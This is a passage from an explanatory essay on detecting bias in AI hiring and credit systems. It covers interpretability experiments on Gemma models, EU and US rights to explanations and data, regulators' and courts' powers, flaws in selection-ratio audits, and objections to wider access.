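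The models then answered work-related questions from users who mentioned their race, gender or income. The expertise scores varied between groups, though not always in line with stereotypes. Gemma-2-9B, for example, had high scores for low-income, Hispanic and Black users. The reading level of the answers varied with income but barely with race or gender.

Fuentes and Mueller tested hiring decisions with the same kind of résumés that Karvonen and Marks used. Pushing the activations along the expertise direction changed the decisions. Gemma-2-2B hired 49.6 percent of candidates without a push, 74.6 percent when its activations were pushed towards expertise and 24.8 percent when they were pushed the other way. Without a push, none of the models hired significantly different shares of Black and white candidates or of men and women.

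Fuentes and Mueller conclude that the models had internal differences in the hiring test that did not appear in their decisions. But their appendix reports no significant differences between groups in the expertise scores for that test either, so the evidence for hidden differences comes from the work-related questions. The hiring test was also small. Gemma-2-9B hired 89 of 111 white men and 85 of 111 white women, and a test this small could easily miss a gap of the size found in most recent audits.

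Whether an internal difference counts as a bias depends on the definition. Fuentes and Mueller include any influence of race, gender or income on how a model internally represents a person's ability. A narrower definition covers only differences in outputs, because only outputs affect people. The best argument for the wider definition is that an internal difference with no effect today might have one under an untested prompt. Adding a company description to the prompt, for example, widened one model's gap from almost zero to 11 points.

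However, a model can represent a person's gender, as it must to write "she", without using it to judge them. The experiments with the expertise direction used pushes at least five times the average difference between the expert and novice sentences, but the natural differences between groups may be too small to change any decision. Income is also a reasonable, if weak, clue to someone's expertise when the model does not know their occupation, and many of the differences shrank once the user stated one.

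Researchers could test whether the internal difference in expertise scores affects people by giving one group the other group's average score, holding everything else fixed, and checking whether decisions change. If decisions stayed the same across many realistic prompts, an auditor would have little reason to object to the difference.

### What the law lets people demand

Few affected people could get activations or logs by asking, but several laws give them, or someone acting for them, a right to some information. In the European Union, these include the AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. In the United States, the main examples are the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and New York City's Local Law 144 on hiring tools.

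| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who can use it | What they receive | Would it reveal a group difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 86 | Start date passed in August 2026, but may have no effect until December 2027 | Person harmed by a decision | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | No |
| GDPR, Article 15 | In force since 2018 | Person subject to an automated decision | Their own data and an explanation of how the system used it | Not from one answer |
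| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Fully applicable since February 2024 | Any platform user | Main criteria behind recommendations | No |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Non-public data available since October 2025 | Approved researchers | Platform data for a specific study | Yes, if the data identify groups |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | In force | Rejected credit applicant | Main reasons for the refusal | No |
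| Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 2023 | Anyone, once the employer publishes the audit | Selection rates by sex and race | Yes, but not its cause |

*Article 86* of the EU AI Act lets people request an explanation from the organisation that used the system, such as an employer or bank, when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It applies only to high-risk systems, which include those used in hiring, credit scoring and education. Van den Bulck and colleagues point out that developers in these fields leave protected attributes out of the model's inputs. An explanation based on SHAP could therefore satisfy a rejected applicant's request without revealing that a proxy for a protected attribute had lowered the applicant's score.

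It is unclear whether a rejected applicant can use the right in Article 86 before December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems of this kind from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, including the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. It did not postpone Article 86, which therefore falls under the general starting date of 2 August 2026 in the EU AI Act's *Article 113*.

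The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025, after a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company might give a counterfactual explanation, describing how far different personal data would have changed the result.

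Such an answer might not reveal that women receive lower scores than men with the same income. Applicants could learn more by requesting their own scores and comparing them, but volunteers may not be typical of all applicants. The right to an explanation is also limited to decisions that are essentially automated. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the court counted credit scores as such decisions when a lender relies heavily on them, so the right might also cover a hiring score that recruiters almost always follow, but perhaps not one they only consult.

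American lenders must give rejected applicants the specific main reasons, such as insufficient income, or tell them how to request the reasons. No general federal rule requires employers to do the same. A lender's reasons do not show how it treated other applicants, and federal rules generally prevent lenders from asking about race or sex for most loans other than mortgages. Many mortgage lenders must report applicants' race and sex along with their lending decisions, which lets researchers compare approval rates between groups.

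### Regulators, researchers and courts

Regulators can ask for much more than an applicant can. Under the amended AI Act, a national equality body can obtain documents about an AI system through the authority that supervises the system. That authority must request them from the company if necessary. The EU's AI Office can inspect companies' premises, appoint outside experts, and order companies to explain their systems and give access to them. It mainly supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems inside the largest platforms and search engines. National authorities would normally handle a hiring program that a vendor builds on another company's model.

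These powers could reveal a difference between groups if the authority used them to run paired tests or compare real outcomes, but many are not yet of much use. According to Data Protection Report (2026), national authorities gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but only countries that have set up an authority can use them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), written around that time, found that only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had fully notified their official contact points, and three more countries were awaiting a final national decision. Companies also have until December 2027 to produce much of the documentation that an equality body would want.

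Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms must publish the main criteria behind their recommendations, in disclosures similar to Google's help page on autocomplete. If a national regulator approves their project, researchers can also request non-public data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to study systemic risks, including discrimination. A team could ask for records of the completions that different users saw for "men need" and "women need". This right would not cover an ordinary employer's screening software.

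Courts can sometimes obtain comparisons that an individual cannot. In the *Meister* case in 2012, the EU Court of Justice ruled that a rejected job applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, but that a national court could count the employer's refusal to disclose anything as one sign of discrimination. In the United States, each side in a lawsuit can demand relevant records from the other. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed Derek Mobley to pursue an age-discrimination claim against the hiring-software company Workday on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Such a case gives lawyers a reason to seek logs covering many applicants, though it takes years to bring and requires a plaintiff who already suspects discrimination.

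### Audits that measure the wrong thing

New York City requires employers to publish the results of an independent audit before they use certain software to screen candidates, and to repeat the audit every year. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. The law covers sex, race and combinations of the two, but not age or disability, and sets no minimum ratio.

This kind of ratio can suggest bias where there is none. Suppose the same software screens applicants for two jobs. For the first, 80 men and 20 women apply, and it selects half of each. For the second, 20 men and 80 women apply, and it selects a tenth of each. In total it selects 42 of 100 men and 18 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.43, although it selected men and women at the same rate for each job.

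The ratio can also hide a bias. If the women who apply are better qualified than the men, a program that takes three points off every woman's score might still select equal shares of both, for a ratio of 1. An auditor who reported each job separately and added a paired test would avoid both mistakes.

The law also applies only when the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that 18 had published audits. The others may have had no such software, considered themselves exempt or broken the law, and applicants cannot tell which.

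### Objections to wider access

Companies object that disclosure would expose trade secrets. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU court ruled that a company making this objection must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides what the customer may see. The objection is weaker against testing a model than against publishing it, because an auditor can report the results of paired tests without revealing how the model works.

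Privacy is harder to reconcile with auditing, because nobody can compare outcomes by race without knowing people's race. EU law tightly restricts the use of data on race, religion and health. Since July 2026, the amended AI Act has allowed any company that provides or uses an AI system to process such data where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The company must first show that other data, including artificial data, would not work, and must delete the sensitive data afterwards. It also must not pass the data to anyone else, which could make an independent audit difficult. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the wider permission creates no duty to check for bias. Developers of high-risk systems will have that duty once the postponed rules take effect.

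Applicants may also use what they learn to game the system. If they know that a program rewards certain words, they can add those words to their CVs, which is a good reason not to publish every weight. Selection rates can still be published, because they don't show applicants how to score higher. Companies can game audits as well. A developer who knows that the auditor will only swap names can train a model to ignore names while it still responds to colleges. The models in Karvonen and Marks's experiments passed the simple test but failed the realistic one, even though no one intended this. Auditors should therefore keep some test cases secret and use prompts like those the employer uses.

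The last objection is cost. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment mostly delayed the requirements without fixing this. The European Union itself cited rising compliance costs, caused by late technical standards and slow national preparations, as a reason for the delay. But the burden varies greatly with the type of check. A paired test on 1,000 applications takes 2,000 requests to the model, and most of the work is making the applications realistic. Inspecting a company's premises or analysing a model's activations requires far more time and expertise. A regulator could begin with paired tests and logs, and ask for deeper access only when those show a difference the company cannot explain.
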